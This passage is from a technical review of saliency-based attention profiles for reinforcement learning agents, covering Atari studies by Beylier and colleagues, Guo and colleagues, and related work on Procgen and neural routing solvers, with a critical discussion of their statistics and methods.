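where R_o is the relevance that falls on the object, A_o is the object's size in pixels, and R_f and A_f are the same quantities for the whole frame. An object with r = 1 has as much relevance per pixel as the frame as a whole. Relevance rose first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. After 40 to 50 epochs it began to rise on the tunnel, and it levelled off there at about epoch 80.

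The researchers repeated this with two other networks.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Dense layers | Relevance during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 3 | 2 | Ball, then paddle, then tunnel |
| Older DQN | 2 | 2 | Ball and paddle about 5 epochs later, tunnel higher in the end |
| Small | 3 | 1 | Ball and paddle very early, tunnel never important |

They relate these differences to depth, but the older network also has fewer filters and half as many hidden units. The agent with the smaller network missed about one ball in four, so it may have ignored tunnels because it rarely survived long enough to benefit from one.

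The size of the replay memory, which stores the past moves DQN learns from, also affected how relevance shifted to the tunnel. With room for 5 million moves, the shift came later and more abruptly than with 1 million, and relevance became more concentrated on the tunnel. With room for 50,000, the shift began earlier but was more gradual and weaker. Gradient maps of the six original runs showed no saliency on the tunnel at any stage, so someone using only gradients would have missed the change in strategy.

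In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 540 PPO agents on six Atari games, with five seeds for each setting. They made perturbation saliency maps for 100 fixed frames per game. They found an average correlation of 0.924 between maps from different seeds, which they describe as highly consistent.

The average correlation of 0.924 across the six games is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the correlation between agents trained with different algorithms or between untrained networks. Two maps of the same frame can agree because blurring an empty background has no effect on either network. Montezuma's Revenge suggests how much agreement can occur without skill, because the agents never scored a point in it. Even if the correlation was 1 in each of the other five games, it must have been at least 6 × 0.924 −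 5 = 0.54 in Montezuma's Revenge.

Guo and colleagues then compared the agents' maps with a model that predicts where expert human players look. The average correlation rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Within each game, similarity to human gaze also correlated with the score during training (average r = 0.813). However, similarity and score both tend to increase with training time, so this correlation does not show that more human-like saliency improves play. A comparison of trained agents from six other algorithms gives better evidence of a link. Similarity and score had an average correlation of 0.631 over five games, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man.

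Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor γ. In Breakout, saliency was mainly on the ball with γ = 0.9 and on the number of remaining lives with γ = 0.9999. A single training setting can therefore change the saliency map even if the algorithm and the network architecture stay the same.

### From a saliency map to an attention profile

Beylier and colleagues reduce the maps of one agent to a short list of numbers, one per object. For each frame, the calculation has four steps:

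1. LRP passes the network's output back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 units. Each unit k receives a relevance R_k.
2. The program keeps the smallest set of units, S, that accounts for at least 90 per cent of the total relevance.
3. For each unit in S, LRP starts again with a relevance of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others, and continues back to the pixels.
4. The program adds up the relevance of the pixels in each object and multiplies the sum by R_k.

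Adding these products over the units and averaging over the set of frames X gives the score of object o:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here p runs over the pixels of the object. Dividing each score by the total for all listed objects turns it into a share.

In this invented example, a network with three hidden units processes one frame of Breakout. The units' relevances are 6, 3 and 1. The first two make up 90 per cent of the total, so the program drops the third.

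| | R_k | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Share of listed objects | | 50% | 14% | 36% | |

The ball's score is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3. That is 50 per cent of the saliency on listed objects, or 37 per cent if the background is included.

The 2025 profile sums each object's relevance without adjusting for size, so large objects tend to score higher. An earlier version of the method, in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), divided an object's relevance by the number of its pixels with nonzero relevance. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* also divided by area.

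### Four training algorithms on one network

Beylier and colleagues trained 160 agents, using ten seeds for each combination of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) and four games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man). All the agents had three convolutional layers and a 512-unit hidden layer, and only the output layer depended on the algorithm. The study therefore compares training algorithms but not architectures.

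"Algorithm" here includes the algorithm's settings. For example, PPO used γ = 0.98 while the others used 0.99, and A2C and PPO collected experience from 100 copies of the game at once.

The 50 fixed frames for each game came from ten trained and ten untrained A2C agents, so they may have been more typical of what A2C agents see than what DQN agents see. To check this, the researchers repeated the Breakout analysis with new frames at each measurement. For DQN and QR-DQN, saliency on the ball and bricks differed from the fixed-frame results at some points in training, but the final profiles were similar.

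### Testing for differences with ANOSIM

To test whether the algorithms really differ, the researchers used analysis of similarities (ANOSIM). For each game, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the profiles of every two agents. Forty agents form 780 pairs, of which 180 share an algorithm and 600 do not. ANOSIM ranks the distances from smallest to largest and compares the average ranks. vegan's *Analysis of Similarities*, the manual page for one implementation, gives the formula

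$$R = \frac{r_B - r_W}{N(N-1)/4}$$

where r_B is the mean rank of distances between groups, r_W is the mean rank within groups and N is the number of agents. If every distance within an algorithm were smaller than every distance between algorithms, r_W would be 90.5 and r_B would be 480.5. Their difference is 390, which is also the divisor for 40 agents, so R would be 1. If the algorithm made no difference, R would be about 0.

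R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. So in all four games, two agents trained with the same algorithm usually had more similar profiles than two trained with different algorithms.

These values also suggest more than a split between DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, and A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. If DQN profiles were indistinguishable from QR-DQN profiles, and A2C profiles from PPO profiles, but the two pairs were far apart, R would be about 0.67. All four results are higher, so the two algorithms in at least one pair must have somewhat different profiles.

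The p-value comes from shuffling the algorithm labels among the agents and recalculating R. The documentation for the researchers' software, scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.anosim*, describes it as the share of shuffles whose R is at least as large as the real one. The researchers shuffled the labels 99 times and got p = 0.01 in every game. This is the smallest possible value with 99 shuffles, because the real labelling counts as one of the 100 arrangements. No shuffle gave an R as large as the real one, but we can't tell from these p-values which game has the strongest evidence. With 9,999 shuffles, the minimum would be 0.0001.

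vegan warns that ANOSIM can confuse a difference between groups with a difference in how spread out they are. If DQN's ten profiles varied widely and PPO's were nearly identical, R could be above zero even if both groups had the same average profile. Spread alone is unlikely to produce values around 0.9, though, because the widely spread group would contain many large distances of its own.

R is also a poor measure of how closely seeds agree in absolute terms, because it uses only ranks and would be the same if every distance were ten times larger. It doesn't show whether agents trained with the same algorithm rank the objects in the same order, which is the subject of the impossibility theorem by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads. One could check this directly for Pong from the 40 individual profiles, which show whether some seeds rank the ball above the opponent's paddle and others below it.

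### What happened when the bricks changed colour

In Breakout, bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents. Beylier and colleagues checked whether this mattered by changing the colour of the bricks and measuring the relative change in score:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

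Each r is an average over ten games. Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, which means these agents scored almost nothing, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which changed a similar number of pixels but did not reduce the scores of agents trained with any of the four algorithms.

This is the study's most convincing link between saliency and behaviour. QR-DQN scored about 400 in the ordinary game, as A2C and PPO did, so its score did not reveal the weakness. The DQN and QR-DQN agents stopped playing well when the bricks changed, so the bricks did affect their choice of action. This is evidence against a purely technical explanation of the profiles, in which maps of Q-values highlight bricks only because future reward depends on how many are left.

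However, the test covers only one game and one kind of change, and A2C and PPO agents are not robust in general. In the HackAtari experiments, recolouring the paddle and ball ruined PPO's play in Breakout. That fits the profiles, in which little of PPO's saliency falls on the bricks, but passing the brick test does not make PPO the safer algorithm.

It is also unclear what the agents used the bricks for. The researchers labelled static objects by their fixed position on the screen, so the brick area probably includes gaps where bricks used to be. A high share could mean that an agent relied on the bricks themselves, on the tunnel or on the shape of the remaining wall.

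### Replay memory as a partial cause

DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer of past moves, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the buffer makes agents rely more on bricks because it lets them learn repeatedly from rare but informative events, such as particular brick patterns. They trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers that could hold 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 moves, using three agents per setting.

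The share of saliency on bricks rose from about 25 per cent with small buffers to about 60 per cent with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. These results are stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms, because only the buffer size changed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* found a change in the same direction, with a larger memory leading to more relevance on the tunnel.

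The experiment shows that part of the apparent difference between algorithms comes from buffer size, an easily changed setting. Buffer size had a weaker effect on QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to that algorithm's reliance on bricks. The experiment also doesn't show that rare events are the reason for the effect, because a small buffer holds mostly recent moves, which makes the training data more like that of A2C and PPO in several ways at once.

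### Pong with a second ball

Beylier and colleagues also wrote three versions of Pong to see how reward affects the profile. They trained A2C agents on each.

| Version | Ball 1 | Ball 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Normal points | Absent |
| Distractor | Normal points | No reward |
| Dual | Normal points | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

Agents had more saliency on ball 1 in the distractor version and on ball 2 in the dual version. Across 50 agents per version, ANOSIM gave R = 0.97 for the difference between distractor and dual profiles, again with p = 0.01. Swapping the balls' colours and retraining did not change the pattern.

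The researchers put 20 agents per version through 100 trials in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents mostly hit the ball that had more saliency in their profile. Agents trained with the distractor still had some saliency on ball 2, and they sometimes went for it even though it had never brought them any reward. These choices suggest that the saliency on ball 2 reflected a real influence on the agents, not a fault in the method.

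The two versions differ in more than reward. In the distractor game, ball 2 bounces off the opponent's paddle, while in the dual game it passes straight through. Ball 2 therefore moves differently in the two games, which could explain some of the difference between the agents' profiles. The opponent's paddle also always follows the height of ball 1, so an agent could get information about ball 1 from the opponent, as in ordinary Pong. The profile would then count that information under the opponent instead of ball 1.

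### What held across saliency methods

The researchers repeated their main analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation, using five agents per algorithm for the Atari games.

| Result | Across the four methods |
|---|---|
| Profiles differ between algorithms | Held in Breakout and Space Invaders |
| DQN and QR-DQN have high saliency on bricks | Held |
| A2C and PPO have low saliency on bricks | Weaker with SmoothGrad |
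| Ball preference in two-ball Pong | Held, but clearest with LRP |
| Exact share of each object | Differed |
| Saliency on the agent's score in two-ball Pong | Higher with the three other methods than with LRP |

Beylier and colleagues suggest that blurry saliency maps explain some of the disagreements. In Breakout, SmoothGrad may spread saliency from the ball or the score onto the bricks. In Pong, saliency from a paddle near the top of the screen may spread to the score above it. The order of the objects in a profile is therefore more reliable than their percentages, and differences between two groups of agents are even more reliable.

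The agreement is less independent than it looks, because the three alternative methods measure how the pixels affect the last hidden layer, not the network's output. They therefore don't use the weights between that layer and the output.

As with Noise Sensitivity, two agents that detect the same objects but use them differently could have identical maps, but LRP would assign different relevances to their hidden units. The three methods therefore confirm that the algorithms produce different internal representations, but add little evidence about how the agents use those representations to choose actions.

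LRP put the most saliency on objects in the two-ball games, and the researchers take this as support for using it as their main method. Saliency concentrated on objects makes the profiles easier to read, but it does not show that LRP is faithful to the agent, because an agent may use parts of the background.

None of these checks involved randomising the weights. Beylier and colleagues rely instead on having kept the frames fixed. A method that behaved like an edge detector would give the same profile throughout training, because the edges in the frames never change. The profiles did change and came to differ between algorithms, so they must depend on the weights to some extent. They could still all contain a constant bias towards certain objects.

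### Object size, speed and labelling

Beylier and colleagues measured some of that bias by doubling the size of the ball in Pong and leaving the paddles unchanged. The ball's share of saliency was higher than in the normal game even before training began. An untrained agent has no strategy, so this increase came from the game image and the saliency method. During training, saliency on the paddles fell, whereas it rose slightly in the normal game. The agents also learned faster, in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million, which suggests that the larger ball changed their strategy as well.

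Changing speed gives a cleaner comparison because the objects look the same. With a faster ball and normal paddles, saliency on the agent's own paddle grew until it exceeded that on the opponent's. This makes sense if a faster ball leaves less room for error in positioning the paddle. Both experiments used only three agents per setting.

To test the effect of labelling errors, the researchers used a single agent that parks a remote-controlled car in simulation. They divided the scene into objects at four levels of detail and corrupted the labels at random. With a few large objects, deleting a label distorted the profile most, but with many small parts, swapping labels distorted it more.

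Area matters most when someone compares different objects within one profile. Suppose the bricks in a Breakout frame cover 1,000 pixels, the paddle 20 and the ball 2. A map with the same saliency everywhere would give the bricks 98 per cent of the saliency on these objects. If the bricks instead have 60 per cent and the ball 30, each pixel of the ball is 250 times as bright as a pixel of the bricks. A person looking at the map would see a bright ball and a barely visible wall, and might conclude that the ball matters most, although the bricks have the largest share in the profile. Comparing the bricks' share between DQN and PPO avoids this problem, because the bricks are the same size in both.

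Another drawback of shares is that they must add up to 100 per cent, so a change in one object's score also changes the other objects' shares. If the ball's score falls from 4 to 1 and the bricks' score stays at 2, the bricks' share rises from 33 to 67 per cent. Plotting the raw scores next to the shares would show which object's score changed.

### What the frames and object lists leave out

Every frame had to show all the listed objects without overlap. This makes scoring simple, but it excludes moments when the ball touches the paddle or passes through the wall, which may be when the agent's decision matters most. It also excludes frames with no ball. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* describes a Breakout agent that sometimes lost the ball and then kept pressing right forever instead of launching a new one. An attention profile could not reveal this problem, because the dataset would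 exclude the frames where it occurs.

The lists of objects affect the results too. The list for Ms. Pac-Man contains Pac-Man, the ghosts, the lives, the fruit and the score, but leaves out the pellets, which are a major source of points and were central to Sundar's reading of her maps. The high R for this game shows that the algorithms divide saliency differently among the five listed objects, but it does not measure how much they differ in their reliance on pellets.

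Each game has its own list of objects, so a profile from Pong cannot be compared directly with one from Breakout. In all four games, profiles differ between algorithms and change early in training. It is still an open question whether DQN's reliance on bricks in Breakout reflects a general tendency that takes another form in Space Invaders. Beylier and colleagues also point out that object labels can hide relations such as distance and speed. For example, an agent that uses the gap between ball and paddle could have the same profile as one that uses each position separately.

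### Evidence on architecture in game agents

Blüml and colleagues' HackAtari results suggested that architecture affects how well agents adapt, but did not cleanly separate its effect from that of training. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of saliency. It uses PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, with two networks that have the same convolutional layers. Impala keeps a separate weight for each position in the final feature map, while Impoola averages each feature over all positions before applying weights.

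The researchers drew gradient maps for the space shooter Starpilot and measured the share of pixels below a tenth of the map's scale. A higher share means more concentrated saliency. For Impoola's policy, the share rose from about 0.72 to 0.82 as the image grew from 64 by 64 to 112 by 112 pixels. Impala's policy maps stayed diffuse on new levels. Maps of the value estimate changed little for either network.

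Both networks learned with PPO, so this comparison is better evidence for an effect of architecture than one in which the training algorithm also differs. But it covers only one game, and it measures how widely saliency spreads, not which objects it falls on. Each agent's maps also came from its own play, so the two sets of maps show different frames. Impoola played better at high resolution, and some of the difference in saliency may reflect the situations that a better player reaches.

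*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent during training, including DQN, PPO and one with a Transformer network. Its visual comparison focuses on DQN and an agent that receives extra reward for curiosity. The curiosity-rewarded agent's saliency settled on platform edges and collectible items, while DQN's stayed diffuse. These two agents were chosen because their maps contrasted most, so the comparison cannot show how large such differences usually are.

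None of these studies tests whether object profiles differ more between architectures than between seeds. Researchers could extend Beylier and colleagues' design to test this by training ten agents on each of two networks with the same algorithm, scoring them all on the same frames and running ANOSIM with the network as the label.

### Cross-seed agreement in routing solvers

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) comes closer to that design, but it examines neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time. Nobody has shown that its results carry over to agents that play games from pixels.

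Afifi combined three encoders, which process the problem, with two decoders, which choose the next stop. One encoder uses attention, another uses a graph, and the third adds specialised sub-networks to the graph encoder. The "hard-mask" decoder can choose only stops that obey all the rules, such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. The "recourse" decoder can break the rules during training but incurs a penalty, so it has to learn to follow them. For each of the six combinations, Afifi compared gradient explanations from four seeds.

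| Encoder | Same top stop | Same main type of information, hard mask | Same main type, recourse | Trained-to-random ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.50–0.51 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| Graph | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| Graph with sub-networks | 0.50–0.51 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 3.5 |

Explanations of two agents trained with different seeds had the same most important stop only about half the time, whatever the architecture. They matched more often on the most important type of information, such as demand, distance or delivery times, and how often they did so clearly depended on the architecture. The consistency of explanations can therefore depend on their level of detail. The same may be true in games, where explanations of two agents could both show that ghosts matter but highlight different ghosts.

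The last column gives a reason not to treat the attention encoder's high agreement as a success. Afifi altered the most salient stop and counted how often the solver changed its choice, first with trained weights and then with random ones. With the attention encoder, the trained solver changed its choice only 1.7 times as often as the random one. Afifi concludes that part of this encoder's saliency comes from its architecture and not from learning. That part would be the same for every seed, so it may partly explain why this encoder's explanations are the most reproducible.

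Afifi also compared gradients with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Altering the stop that each method ranked highest changed the solver's choice almost equally often, with averages within 0.02 of each other. The methods are about equally faithful by this measure, but they highlight different information. For the attention encoder, plain gradients assigned about 60 per cent of the saliency to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40 per cent, to delivery times.

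The two findings are compatible because the test works on whole stops, while the disagreement is about which facts about a stop matter. A method can pick the right stop for the wrong reason and still score well. Similarly, masking the ball in Breakout can show that the agent needs the ball, but not whether it uses the ball's height, direction or brightness.
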